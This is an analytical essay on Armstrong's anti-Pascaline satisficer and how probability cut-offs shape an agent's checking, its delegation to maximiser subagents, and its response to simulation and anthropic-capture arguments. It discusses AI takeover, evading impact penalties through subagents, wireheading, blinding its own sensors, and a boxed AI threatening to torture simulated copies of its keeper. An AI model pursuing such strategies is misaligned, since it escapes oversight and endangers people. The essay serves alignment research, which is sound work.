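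Combining the two has a drawback, because a charge gives the agent something new to minimise. Arbital warns that an agent built to keep its side effects small might minimise them as far as it can, and so find any flaw in how its designers measure them. An agent that pays for resources could do the same with the charge. It would also accept as much doubt as it is allowed whenever that lowered the charge. If it picks the cheapest of many plans with an estimated doubt of at most 0.001, it will tend to pick one whose doubt it has underestimated, because careless plans often cost less.

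### Jobs that never count as finished

The cut-off helps only if the agent's doubt can fall below it. Suppose no test can remove a doubt of 0.0012, perhaps because the agent suspects that its whole world is a simulation. More cameras can bring its other doubts ever closer to zero, so its value rises towards 9.988 without reaching it. If ε is 0.001, the agent again keeps checking forever. It could stop if ε were 0.01, but it would then also accept plans that fail one time in a hundred.

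A job that has to stay done creates a similar problem. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that cares only about painting one car red. It could still use energy to make extra sure that the car was red, and to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Armstrong's cut-off would prevent the extra checking but not necessarily the defences. If there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody repaints the car, the total risk stays within an allowance of 0.001 for ten years but exceeds it in the eleventh. An agent that has to keep the car red for a century will therefore have a reason to guard it, while one that only has to paint it by one o'clock can stop once it has done so.

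Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with many goals will want all the universe's resources if there is even one goal it can never be certain it has achieved. Uncertainty alone doesn't have this effect on an agent with Armstrong's cut-off, which can ignore its doubt about that goal if the doubt is small enough. But the agent must be able to bring its combined doubt about all its goals below the cut-off, and none of the goals can be open-ended. An agent that wants ten paperclips and as much gold as possible will keep seeking gold even after it is satisfied about the paperclips.

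Very difficult jobs have the opposite problem if the agent also keeps the upper cut-off. Suppose the best available policy has only a 0.0008 chance of producing the ten clips. With ε at 0.001, the agent ignores that chance, values the attempt at 0 and may not try. If a policy with a 0.0011 chance becomes available, the agent values it at 0.011 and will put great effort into pursuing it.

An agent whose utility is capped at ten can do without the upper cut-off. It would then value the 0.0008 chance at 0.008 units and make the attempt. That isn't obviously an improvement, because if using resources carries no penalty, the agent will put everything it can into slightly raising a tiny chance of success, and its designers might prefer it to give up.

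### Tampering with the agent's doubt

Armstrong described the satisficer in terms of its current doubt. If the agent reapplies the cut-off whenever its beliefs change, anyone who can move its doubt across the cut-off can start or stop its work. Suppose its doubt is 0.0008 and a camera salesman raises it to 0.0011 by spreading a rumour about faulty cameras. The agent starts checking again, and will pay the salesman up to 0.011 units for a new camera that brings its doubt back to 0.0008. A maximiser would pay only up to 0.003 units for the same camera.

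Someone who wants the agent to stop early can give it false evidence that the clips exist. If its doubt is 5 per cent, then to stop it needs evidence about 53 times more likely if the clips exist than if they don't. An inspector's certificate could easily be that strong, and forging one is much easier than supplying the trillionfold evidence that Bostrom's mugger would have needed to get past the upper cut-off. An agent that allows for forgery will give certificates less weight, but a forger who is better than it expects can still fool it.

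Checks can also give false assurance when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Once they had a complete solution, they tried to verify it 99.5 per cent of the time on average, yet many incorrect solutions remained. When a check correctly exposed an error, the agents repaired it only 49 per cent of the time. The best agent repaired 76 per cent and the worst 24 per cent. If agents like these put their chance of being wrong at one in a thousand whenever a check passed, Armstrong's rule would let them stop even though their actual failure rate was far higher.

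An agent might also try to lower its doubt by damaging its own means of checking. This does not work if its utility depends on actual paperclips and it reasons correctly, because breaking a camera doesn't make the clips any more likely to exist. The danger arises if the designers make the agent's own confidence the goal. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* warned that such an agent would want to hold certain beliefs, which could conflict with its need for accurate ones. It could also alter its beliefs directly, a form of what AI researchers call wireheading. And if its goal were to stay confident, it would have a reason to blind itself once it reached the required level, because new evidence could lower its confidence.

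Armstrong's agent has a milder version of this fault. Once its doubt is below the cut-off, it gains nothing from a working camera, so it will switch the camera off if running it uses any resources.

An agent that fixes its whole policy at the start, as Armstrong's original design does, won't change its plans because of a rumour, but it may also ignore a failure that it can plainly see. Suppose it initially gives a probability of 0.0003 to a fire that destroys its clips, and 0.0005 to all other failures combined. A policy of doing nothing after a fire has a total doubt of 0.0008, which is small enough to ignore, so its value is 10, the same as that of a policy of making new clips. If the fire breaks out, the agent may do nothing, although it knows that it has no clips left. An agent that acted on its current doubt would make ten more.

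### No pressure, but no penalty

Armstrong ended his post with the caveat that the agent might still make more clips than the job requires. He called the design "un-optimising" because it removes the pressure to do more, but not "anti-optimising", because it doesn't make doing more any worse than stopping. Once the agent's doubt is below the cut-off, its value is 10 whether it stops, makes a thousand more clips or covers the Earth in cameras.

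The paperclip maker's behaviour depends on details that neither the utility function nor the cut-off determines. Arbital raises the same problem with its 95 per cent rule, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes. It adds that programmers can make many steps in an agent's reasoning take the best option found just as easily as any option that is good enough. If the planning program sorts its plans by reliability and starts at the top, the paperclip maker will choose the plan with the most cameras, even though it gains nothing from them.

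The agent is also indifferent to people. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, a post from the same series, Armstrong tried to define a satisficer that matches the common picture of an agent that makes little effort and leaves the world mostly alone. A commenter observed that if making ten paperclips takes about as much effort as making ten paperclips and killing all humans, a satisficer may choose whichever plan its search finds first. Armstrong agreed and said this was why he wanted to penalise such side effects directly.

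In that post, he requires that the agent not have a large impact for a small gain in utility, not give effective help to a maximiser with the same goal, and not effectively resist an agent with the opposite goal. The anti-Pascaline satisficer can fail the first test whenever its doubt is above the cut-off, because if resources are free it will accept any impact for a gain of 0.011. It can also fail the last. If an enemy of paperclips threatens to melt the ten clips, the agent's doubt that it will have them at the deadline rises, and if that doubt goes above the cut-off, the agent will use everything it has to resist.

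Another commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* suggested making the agent consider its options roughly in order of their effort and side effects, and take the first one that is good enough. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun, and would almost certainly never get as far as destroying the sun. The paperclip maker could use the same method, with its cut-off as the standard for good enough. It would make ten clips and perhaps two spares, and stop. The hard part is putting the options in the right order, which requires a measure of side effects that covers everything people care about.

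A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline satisficer* proposed adding a penalty instead. Once the agent had achieved its goal with a high enough probability, every further clip or camera would reduce its utility, which would make the design anti-optimising. The reply was that the agent could get round this by spending a few resources on subagents that don't have the penalty.

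## Satisficers that build or become other agents

An agent that can regard its job as done might do that job by building or becoming an agent that can never regard its job as done. Armstrong raised this danger for satisficers in general in 2011, and in *Anti-Pascaline agent* he examined what happens to the cut-off when an agent designs other agents.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

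The earlier *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a satisficer that has a target for its expected utility and can rewrite its own program. If some plan would reach the target, a maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well, because it takes the best action at every step and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Becoming a maximiser is therefore another way to reach the target, and an easier one when the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple. A commenter asked whether a satisficer with good enough prospects wouldn't be satisfied to stay as it was. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser is enough to meet the target, while staying a satisficer might not be.

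A satisficer is permitted to rewrite itself as a maximiser, and a commenter called BruceyB found a case where it has to. Sally, whose target is nine expected paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down in favour of ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine because they meet her target, so her expectation before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser, she would take the ten, so her expectation is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Only the maximiser meets the target, so Sally rewrites herself as one before the toss.

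Another commenter objected that the example depends on which kind of satisficer Sally is. If her utility is capped at nine, she values nine and ten paperclips equally, so she expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself and has no reason to do it. She also doesn't need to rewrite herself if she chooses a whole policy in advance, since she can plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong inferred that a satisficer that chooses policies would often behave like a maximiser already, and that one unable to work out every situation beforehand might become a maximiser as a precaution. A satisficer that chooses policies would still have some freedom, though. With a target of 8.5, both of Sally's plans would be good enough, and her tie-breaking rule would decide between them.

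Armstrong explained the asymmetry in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, posted in 2017. A satisficer in effect gives every policy a score of 1 if its expected utility reaches the target and 0 otherwise. A policy with a higher expected utility never gets a lower score, so a satisficer can always accept a maximiser's choice. A maximiser may have to reject a satisficer's choice, because a policy that scores 1 may be far from the best. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) calls a property of an AI system reflectively stable if the system preserves it when given the choice to modify itself. Being a satisficer isn't reflectively stable, as Armstrong noted in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, because a satisficer can design a successor that isn't one.

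The anti-Pascaline satisficer has a capped utility and can choose a whole policy at the start, so the game show doesn't cause it problems. With a cap of ten, it would plan to refuse the nine paperclips. But it can still delegate its work to a maximiser. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the agent's own efforts would leave a doubt of 0.005 about whether it has its ten clips, for a value of 9.95. If it builds a capped maximiser to do the work, the doubt will fall to 0.0005. This is below ε, so the agent ignores it, values the policy at 10, and builds the maximiser. Once the clips are made, the agent is satisfied, but the maximiser isn't and goes on installing cameras. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post thought the real problem with satisficers was that a simple way to satisfice is often to build a maximising helper, which may carry on unsupervised afterwards.

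Banning subagents is difficult. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, posted in September 2015, Armstrong pointed out that an agent limited to a certain amount of computing can create a subagent without the limit, as long as creating it doesn't take too much computing. A ban would need a definition of a subagent, and he could find no good one. A corporation might be a subagent, or an employee, or a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be a work of art or a very slow computer. His best idea was to look for things that react and plan. For example, a meteor heading for Earth would normally have an enormous effect, so if something diverts it, an agent is probably present. But a subagent could be programmed not to react in the way the definition specified. He thought it more promising to limit an agent's total influence on the world, which would restrict its subagents without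 having to identify them, although the definition of influence might have loopholes too.

### Choosing a cut-off for a subagent

The coupon worlds in *Anti-Pascaline agent* involve a narrower kind of delegation. The agent must send out a subagent with the same utility function, and can choose only the subagent's cut-off. The subagent applies its cut-off separately to each offer it receives, whereas the agent judges everything that might happen. Armstrong devised seven worlds to prove that the best cut-off for the subagent can be lower than the agent's own, higher or the same. The agent therefore does not always move step by step towards being a maximiser, as it might if the best choice were always lower.

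A coupon C(p) pays 1 unit of utility with probability p, and 2C(p) pays 2 units with the same probability. Each coupon costs ε², which is a millionth of a unit if ε is 0.001, so the price only breaks ties. The subagent buys a coupon when p is above the subagent's cut-off.

| World | What the subagent is offered | Chance of any prize if it buys everything | Best policy for the agent | Cut-off the subagent needs |
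|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | C(0.75ε) | 0.75ε | Buy nothing | At least 0.75ε |
| W2 | C(1.5ε) | 1.5ε | Buy | Below 1.5ε |
| W3 | C(0.75ε), twice | About 1.5ε | Buy both | Below 0.75ε |
| W4 | C(1.5ε) or nothing, with equal probability | 0.75ε | Buy nothing | At least 1.5ε |
| W5 | C(1.5ε) or 2C(1.5ε), with equal probability | 1.5ε | Buy either | Below 1.5ε |
| W6 | C(0.75ε) or 2C(1.5ε), with equal probability | 1.125ε | Buy either | Below 0.75ε |
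| W7 | C(0.75ε) or 2C(1.05ε), with equal probability | 0.9ε | Buy nothing | At least 1.05ε |

The agent can give the subagent its own cut-off in W1, W2 and W5. It needs to give the subagent a lower one in W3 and W6, and a higher one in W4 and W7. Armstrong's summary names W2 as the first world that needs a lower cut-off, but his calculations show that he meant W3.

In W3, with ε at 0.001, each coupon has a 0.00075 chance of paying out, so a subagent with a cut-off of 0.001 would refuse both. But the chance that at least one pays is just under 0.0015, so the agent values the pair at about 0.0015 units and wants the subagent to buy them.

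The subagent in W4 makes the opposite mistake. When it sees the coupon, it knows that the offer has been made, so its chance of winning is 0.0015, which is large enough to count. The agent has to decide earlier, when the chance of an offer is only ½. Its chance of winning is then ½ × 0.0015 = 0.00075, which it ignores, so it wants the subagent to refuse.

The last two worlds combine these effects. In W6, the chance of winning 2 units is ½ × 1.5ε = 0.75ε, which is too small to count by itself. The other coupon adds ½ × 0.75ε, bringing the chance of winning at least 1 unit to 1.125ε. The agent therefore counts every win as 1 unit and wants the subagent to buy whichever coupon it sees. A subagent with a cut-off of ε would buy only the better coupon, and the agent would consider the purchase worthless. In W7, the better coupon's chance of paying falls to 1.05ε, so the chance of winning at least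 1 unit is ½ × 0.75ε + ½ × 1.05ε = 0.9ε. The agent now wants neither coupon, but a subagent with a cut-off of ε would still buy the better one.

If the subagent can expect k independent offers, each with the same small chance p of the same prize, its total chance of winning is about kp. The agent wants it to buy when kp is above ε, so the subagent's cut-off should be about ε/k. This is half the agent's own cut-off in W3, where k is 2, and double it in W4, where k is ½. An agent with an ε of 0.001 that expected a thousand offers would choose a cut-off of one in a million, and its subagent would behave almost like a maximiser. The intuition Armstrong set out to test is therefore correct for a subagent that expects many offers, but not for one that may never receive any.

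The mistakes in W4 and W7 lose little because the coupons are cheap, but the same kind of mistake can lose far more. Suppose the coupon in W4 is replaced by a mugger who has an even chance of turning up and a 0.0015 chance of delivering 10^18 units. The agent would want to refuse him, but a subagent with a cut-off of 0.001 would hand over as much as 1.5 × 10^15 units.

Sometimes no cut-off gives the agent what it wants. Suppose the subagent will certainly be able to buy three coupons that each have a 0.0006 chance of paying 1 unit. It also has a one in ten chance of being offered a ticket that costs 0.01 units and has a 0.0015 chance of paying 1,000. The agent wants the coupons, which together are worth about 0.0018 units to it, but not the ticket, because it counts the prize of 1,000 as only 1 unit. Any cut-off low enough for the subagent to buy the coupons will also make it buy the ticket,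 which reduces the value of the whole policy to about 0.00095 units. The agent would have to give its subagent a list of instructions instead of a cut-off.

Financial economists have found a similar conflict between an investor's present and future selves. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) studies investors who want the highest median wealth, which is what clipping leaves if ε is one half. An investor who can bind their future selves to today's plan can't end up with wealth above a fixed ceiling. An investor who knows their future selves will choose again, and plans for it, has some chance of reaching any level of wealth. A naive investor, who keeps making new plans without realising they won't last, takes unlimited risk as the final date approaches.

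### Successors that know more

Armstrong's agent does better when its successors can choose whole policies, as it does. He proved that if the successors will learn something irrelevant to u before they choose, the agent can make them copies of itself.

An agent with a cut-off can have a good reason to let an irrelevant coin toss decide what it does. Suppose the cut-off ε is 0.001 and the agent can make paperclips with either of two machines. The slow one makes nine for certain. The fast one makes ten, but has a 0.0015 chance of exploding, which the agent gives a utility of −10,000. This chance is too large to ignore, so the fast machine has a clipped expected utility of about −5. If the agent tosses a coin and uses the fast machine on heads and the slow one on tails, the chance of an explosion falls to 0.00075. The agent now treats an explosion as if it made nine paperclips, and values the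 policy at about 9.5, more than either machine alone. A maximiser never gains from tossing a coin, because the average of two options can't be better than the better one.

Suppose the agent plans to use a public coin toss that its successor will see before choosing. If the coin lands heads, the successor knows that following the plan would carry a 0.0015 chance of an explosion, so a copy of the agent would refuse to follow it. The copy can get the same result by tossing its own coin.

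The proof generalises this. Let X be the irrelevant fact and M the agent's best policy, which may depend on X. The agent has a source of randomness, so it can generate a private variable Y with the same probabilities as X. Swapping X and Y throughout M gives a new policy, M′, which doesn't use X. Since neither variable affects u, M′ has the same distribution of utilities as M and the same clipped expected utility. A successor that learns whether X is true or false therefore still finds M′ as good as any other policy, and can run it in either case, as the agent wanted. The copies may need a different tie-breaking rule so that they pick M′ from among equally good policies. The theorem also assumes that nobody else cares how the agent reaches its decisions.

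The copies have to stick to their choice. If the paperclip maker tossed its coin and then chose its policy afresh, it would face the same choice as before. The fast machine would be worth −5, the slow one 9, and another toss 9.5, so it would toss the coin for ever and make no paperclips.

The theorem doesn't cover relevant information, which includes most of what a paperclip maker could learn about wire, fires or muggers. In W4, whether the offer arrives is relevant to u. A copy that starts work after the offer arrives will see a 1.5ε chance of a prize and buy the coupon, although the original agent wanted to refuse it. To prevent this, the agent would have to build something other than a copy, such as a successor with a higher cut-off or fixed orders to refuse.

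In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, also from March 2015, Armstrong asked what stable design an agent of this kind would eventually become, and whether that design would still resist muggers. The pressure to change ranges from none, for an agent that makes a single decision, to a great deal, for one that makes trillions of related decisions. An ideal agent could escape the pressure by choosing its whole policy at once, or by remembering all its past decisions and departing from its preferences whenever following them would mean a loss with no gain in return. Real agents have too little memory and foresight to do either perfectly. Armstrong suspected that an agent that almost maximises u might become a true maximiser of some other utility function.

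A successor could be dangerous if it maximised u with the bounds frozen at those of the chosen policy, as Armstrong's agent does once it has chosen. In the example of the two machines, the policy of tossing a coin has bounds of 9 and 10. A successor with these bounds would count an explosion as nine clips, however probable it was. It would value the fast machine at 9.9985 and use it every time, a policy that the original agent values at −5. Freezing only the upper bound is much safer. No mugger's promise could then be worth more than ten clips, even if he offered excellent evidence.

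### Two attempts to get round the cut-off

A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* thought that the agent could cheat by creating a subagent to act as an insurance company. The company would start with a small stock of paperclips and buy every reward less likely than ε from the other subagents at roughly a fair price. A subagent would normally ignore a 0.0005 chance of 10,000 clips. But if it could sell that chance to the company for a guaranteed five clips, it would pursue improbable rewards as if its cut-off were zero.

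The trick works on subagents that count only their own clips, but not on an agent that judges the whole policy by the number of clips in the world. The five clips that the company hands over were already in its store, so the sale leaves the total unchanged. The agent gains only a 0.0005 chance of 10,000 clips, which is still below its cut-off. If the subagent used up four clips to get that chance, the agent counts the whole arrangement as a loss of four.

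The company becomes worthwhile if it can pool enough independent chances. With three of them, the probability that at least one succeeds is just under 0.0015, and the agent values the three together at about 15 clips. But in that case the agent already wants its subagents to pursue these rewards, as it does in W3, and it could get them to do so by lowering their cut-off. The company's one advantage is that it sees all the offers, so it could refuse to buy any unless their combined probability was going to pass the cut-off. If the three chances all depended on the same mugger telling the truth, pooling them would achieve nothing. Selling to an outside buyer would be different because the clips the buyer paid would add to the agent's total, so the agent would sell a 0.0005 chance of 10,000 clips for one clip.

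The same commenter suggested a more direct route, arguing that whatever ε is, the agent would benefit from creating a new version of itself with the same utility function and a cut-off of ε/2, handing over all its resources and then shutting itself down. If each new version did the same, the cut-off would shrink towards zero. Armstrong replied that this didn't seem true, because the agent with the lower cut-off would pursue higher utility by taking risks that the original agent wouldn't take.

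Suppose an agent's cut-off ε is 0.001, and it could build a successor with a cut-off of 0.0005. If someone offers a 0.00075 chance of 10,000 clips for five clips, the successor values the chance at 7.5 clips and accepts. The original agent ignores the chance and counts only the loss of five clips, so it has a reason not to build that successor. More generally, the original could have chosen any policy that the successor would follow. It has already picked the policy with the highest clipped expected utility by its own standard, so building the successor can't improve on it, unless the successor is more capable or other agents treat it differently.

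The commenter is sometimes right when the subagents are short-sighted. A subagent with a cut-off of ε/2 would do what the agent wants in four worlds (W2, W3, W5 and W6), one more than a subagent with a cut-off of ε would. In the other three worlds, the ε/2 subagent would buy coupons that the agent doesn't want.

Armstrong's reply gives less protection to the anti-Pascaline satisficer. A paperclip maker with a lower cut-off checks its ten clips until its doubt is below 0.0005 instead of 0.001, but it doesn't take bigger gambles. If resources are free, the original agent values both results at 10 and has no objection to being replaced. The successor may be equally indifferent to being replaced, and ten such halvings would reduce the cut-off to about one in a million. The satisficer could therefore become a maximiser by this route, although nothing pushes it to.

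### Do AI models behave this way?

Jemal Young doubts that uncertainty about success will turn AI models into maximisers. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (February 2026), Young observes that current models are satisficers and don't seem to reason about reducing their uncertainty as far as possible. Young finds it more plausible that models could acquire open-ended goals if developers train them on open-ended tasks, or reward them for a running total with no end point and no penalty for taking time. The agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* fit this description of satisficers, since they checked almost all their complete solutions but still left many errors in place.

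In the discussion that followed, Young pointed out that models trained to be helpful stop easily. A commenter answered that they stop mainly because they can't continue. Their performance deteriorates as the record of their work grows longer, and they learn only a limited amount from it. The commenter expected a future model with the same values but greater capabilities to maximise. We learn little about whether a model was satisfied if it stopped because it had lost track of its work, and observations of models from early 2026 can't settle what much more capable ones will do.

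Another commenter thought that it would be very unusual for a mind to have no preference between two options, because something nearly always pushes it one way or the other. If so, the anti-Pascaline satisficer is fragile, since it is indifferent to installing more cameras only because it values both stopping and continuing at exactly 10. If its training also left it with a slight liking for certainty, even a millionth of a unit would be enough to make it start checking again, or build a maximiser to check on its behalf. A slight dislike of using resources could instead make it stop.

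## An agent told that its world is simulated

An agent that makes paperclips can check its work by recounting the clips, replacing a faulty camera or calling in a second inspector. These checks don't help if someone is faking everything the agent observes, because the fake cameras and inspectors would all indicate that the clips exist. The agent might suspect this because a stranger claims to control its world, but that claim is easy to ignore. A general argument that simulated observers are common may be harder to ignore.

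### A stranger's claim and a general argument

The mugger in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* claims powers from outside our world, but his story requires so many details to be true that an agent can easily give it a probability far below one in a thousand. A capped utility function also protects the agent, because the worst the mugger can do to a paperclip maker is take away its ten clips.

Bostrom's 2003 argument gives an agent reason to suspect that it is simulated even if nobody has told it so. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of minds like ours, simulated observers will far outnumber the rest, and an observer who can't tell which kind it is should conclude that it is probably simulated. To keep its probability of being simulated below 0.001, an agent would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure that civilisations don't run many such simulations, perhaps because they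 die out too early or choose not to.

Few people are that sure. In *1% Skepticism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a credence (subjective probability) of about 1 per cent, ten times the cut-off, to all radically sceptical possibilities combined. These include the possibilities that he is dreaming and that he came into existence a few moments ago.

David Matolcsi, who writes about AI safety, goes much further in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024). He expects simulators to be especially interested in how people think about simulations, so he believes that whenever he writes about the subject, he is probably in a small simulation containing little besides himself. He puts the chance below a half for time he spends on the beach. A paperclip maker that reasoned this way could push its doubt over the cut-off just by considering whether it was in a simulation, and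 trying to settle the question would make it consider the question even more.

### Do simulated paperclips count?

Being in a simulation counts as a failure only if the agent's utility function defines it as one. Suppose that only clips in the unsimulated world count, that ε is 0.001, and that the agent assigns a probability of 0.0005 to ordinary errors such as miscounting. If its credence that it is in a simulation is 0.0001, its total doubt is about 0.0006, which is below ε, so it can stop. If that credence is 0.01, its total doubt is about 0.0105, which is above ε, and the value of its position falls from 10 to about 9.895. It will then look for ways to find out whether its world is real, but no test can detect a good enough simulation.

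The agent will also go back to counting clips and installing cameras, to reduce the ordinary doubts that it could ignore before.

A capped maximiser would be less affected by the simulation itself. If it can do nothing about being simulated, the possibility lowers the value of all its options equally and so doesn't change its choice. But for the anti-Pascaline satisficer, a failure it can't prevent still uses up the allowance for doubt.

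A commenter on Matolcsi's essay suggested designing a predicting machine to care only about its answers to its makers in the real world. The same idea could work for the paperclip maker, but its designers would have to choose the right constant value for outcomes in simulations. If the agent gets 0 units in every simulation, whatever it does there, it has the problem just described. With 10 units instead, it has only its ordinary doubts left and can stop. A maximiser would behave the same way under both rules.

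The constant of 10 has its own drawback, because anyone who could convince the agent that it was 99.9 per cent likely to be in a simulation could make it regard its job as done before it had bent any wire.

The designers could let simulated clips count instead, but then the agent might simulate ten clips on its own computer, which would take less effort than making them. A better rule counts only clips that exist at the same level as the people who asked for them. If those people are simulated, clips in the same simulation are as real as they are, while clips inside the agent's computer are one level down and don't count. Under this rule, a simulation is a risk only if its operator might tamper with the clips. If the agent has a credence of 0.01 that it is in a simulation, and a one in 50 chance that the operator would delete the clips, this adds only 0.0002 to its doubt. The rule gives no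 clear answer for a simulation that contains only the agent, since nobody in it asked for any clips.

### A sliver of sunlight

Some people hope that an AI might spare humanity if it doubted that its world was real, because it would have to give up very little to do so. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI that surrounded the Sun with a shell of solar collectors could preserve Earth's sunlight by leaving a hole in about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the shell's area.

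Yudkowsky doesn't think the AI would do this. He compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to pay. Humanity couldn't count on trading its labour for the light either, because the AI could probably use the same light to produce more than humans would.

The possibility of a test might supply the missing reason. Suppose a maximiser cares only about the energy it collects, and would lose everything if it failed a test of how it treats its creators. It should leave the hole if its credence in such a test is above about 4.5 × 10^−10. Armstrong's agent, with ε at 0.001, would take the light unless its credence was above 0.001, about 2.2 million times higher. Between those two credences, the cut-off that protects the agent from muggers would also lead it to take Earth's sunlight.

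The maximiser has less reason to leave a hole if the simulator could be running a rival test. A simulator might want to see how efficiently an AI can use a star, and would then mark it down for leaving a hole. The maximiser has to compare the probabilities of the two tests, which is hard when both are around one in a billion.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes making the friendly test more probable by promising to run it. Rolf Nelson suggested a version of this idea on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls it anthropic capture. In Matolcsi's version, humans who have built a safe superintelligence spend a small part of their resources simulating civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the humans watch what it does.

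To pass, the AI must prevent other dangerous AIs from arising, but otherwise leave people alive and free. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm people, and do so before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails can expect at best a server to run on.

An AI that really has taken over the world faces the same choice and can't tell that it isn't in a simulation. A paperclip maximiser that spares humanity loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is being tested, so it should spare humanity if its credence that it is being tested is above one in eleven. If the simulators offered a million planets, a credence of about one in a million would be enough. Armstrong's agent would still ignore the larger offer at any credence up to 0.001.

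Matolcsi proposes different terms for an AI with a bounded goal, which the paperclip maker has. If the AI hands power to a successor aligned with humanity, the simulators guarantee that it will achieve its goal. If it keeps power but leaves people alone, they give it an even chance. If it harms people, they give it at most one chance in four. The table shows the clipped values of these choices, assuming that the agent is sure to get its ten clips if its world is real, and that the chance after harming people is exactly one in four.

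| Credence in the test | Hands over power | Leaves people alone | Harms people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.0015 | 10 | 10 | 9.989 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.95 | 9.925 |

At a credence of 0.0001, the agent ignores the test and is indifferent between all three choices. At 0.0015, harming people would bring a 0.0011 chance of failure, which is slightly too large to ignore. Leaving them alone would bring a 0.00075 chance, which is small enough to ignore, so the agent has a reason to spare people but none to give up power. It prefers to hand over power only in the last row.

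A malicious simulator who rewarded harm on the same terms would have the same influence. An agent that assigns him a probability of 0.0001 will ignore him, and one that assigns 0.01 will do what he wants if nothing else weighs against it. If designers set ε high enough for the agent to ignore him, it will ignore the benevolent simulator too.

At 0.01 the agent also has to avoid checking whether its world is simulated. Under Matolcsi's rules, an AI fails if it makes any effort to test the simulation hypothesis before it has rewritten its code. A paperclip maker that built larger computers to look for flaws in its world could therefore lose the paperclips it was trying to secure.

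Matolcsi's plan met several objections. Soares argued that the successful humans might be too few to offer enough in exchange. A 20 per cent estimate of humanity's chance of success doesn't imply that 20 per cent of the branches of a quantum multiverse succeed, because the outcome may already be almost fixed. If success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors would make up about one in 4 × 10^22 branches, and all their matter together would scarcely be enough to secure the losers a single star. Matolcsi replied that the simulators could come from any civilisation similar enough to have had the same idea, even one that diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares answered that such distant civilisations would have a great many other doomed populations to rescue.

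Another objection is that sparing Earth may slow the AI down. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. This is about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, but vastly more than the AI would lose by leaving a hole in a shell around one star. Allowing for aliens who might reach some regions first, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI no more than one part in a hundred million, and thinks that enough people would be willing to give up more than that.

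Commenters also doubted that the survivors would keep the promise once they were safe. One compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money. Another reply was that a young AI would give the promise even odds of being kept and would still want to follow the deal.

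Matolcsi conceded that an AI might refuse to give up a planet it can see for the sake of simulators it can't. He guessed that such an AI wouldn't be capable of the complicated plot needed to take over the world. Armstrong's cut-off makes his guess less reassuring, because designers could build the cut-off into an agent of any ability.

### Changing an agent's mind by running simulations

Simulators can make it more credible that an agent is simulated by running more copies of it. Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, uses the name "simulation capture" for an idea of Armstrong's in which a superintelligent AI is trapped in a box and can only compute and talk. The AI tells its keeper that it is running a million conscious copies of him, all hearing the same speech, and will torture them unless he lets it out. The keeper then has to ask how likely it is that he is the original. The threat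 comes from a stranger, but its probability comes from the general simulation argument.

Matolcsi describes a similar trick that works on a machine that only makes predictions. Humanity asks an honest Oracle whether its president, in ten years, will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to them. War looks like the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that distant civilisations could run millions of simulations of this moment using few resources, each containing little more than an Oracle and what it observes. It also concludes that most of these civilisations would probably prefer the aliens to win, and that they could make the simulated president approve of giving in and regret going to war. The Oracle thinks it is probably in one of these simulations, so it predicts approval for giving in. If its world is real, its answer helps the aliens gain real planets,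 even though the simulators have never contacted it.

The same method can work on the paperclip maker and needs far fewer copies, because the agent's credence in being a copy only has to pass 0.001. Suppose that one civilisation in a million simulates agents like it, and that it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the real or simulated agents that share its observations. If each simulating civilisation runs 100 copies for every real agent in a civilisation, the agent's credence in being a copy is 0.0001, and it ignores the possibility. If each runs 10,000, the agent's credence rises to about 0.01, which is above the threshold.

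This calculation assumes that the simulating civilisations exist somewhere. The agent might instead believe that there is only one history, with a one-in-a-million chance of containing a simulator. If it fixes its policy at the start, as in Armstrong's original design, it will give that possibility a weight of one in a million, however many copies the simulator runs. The number of copies can sway only an agent that acts on its current estimate of which copy it is.

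Several commenters on Matolcsi's proposal thought that the number of simulations shouldn't matter, only the chance that humans succeed and how much they would give the AI. Matolcsi agreed that this holds for a maximiser, which would respond equally to a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each and to one with a reward of ten million. He preferred the million because an AI might not be a maximiser. His reason applies to a paperclip maker that acts on its current beliefs and ignores probabilities below 0.001. One simulation may leave its credence that it is simulated below that cut-off, where no reward has any effect, while a million may raise it well above.

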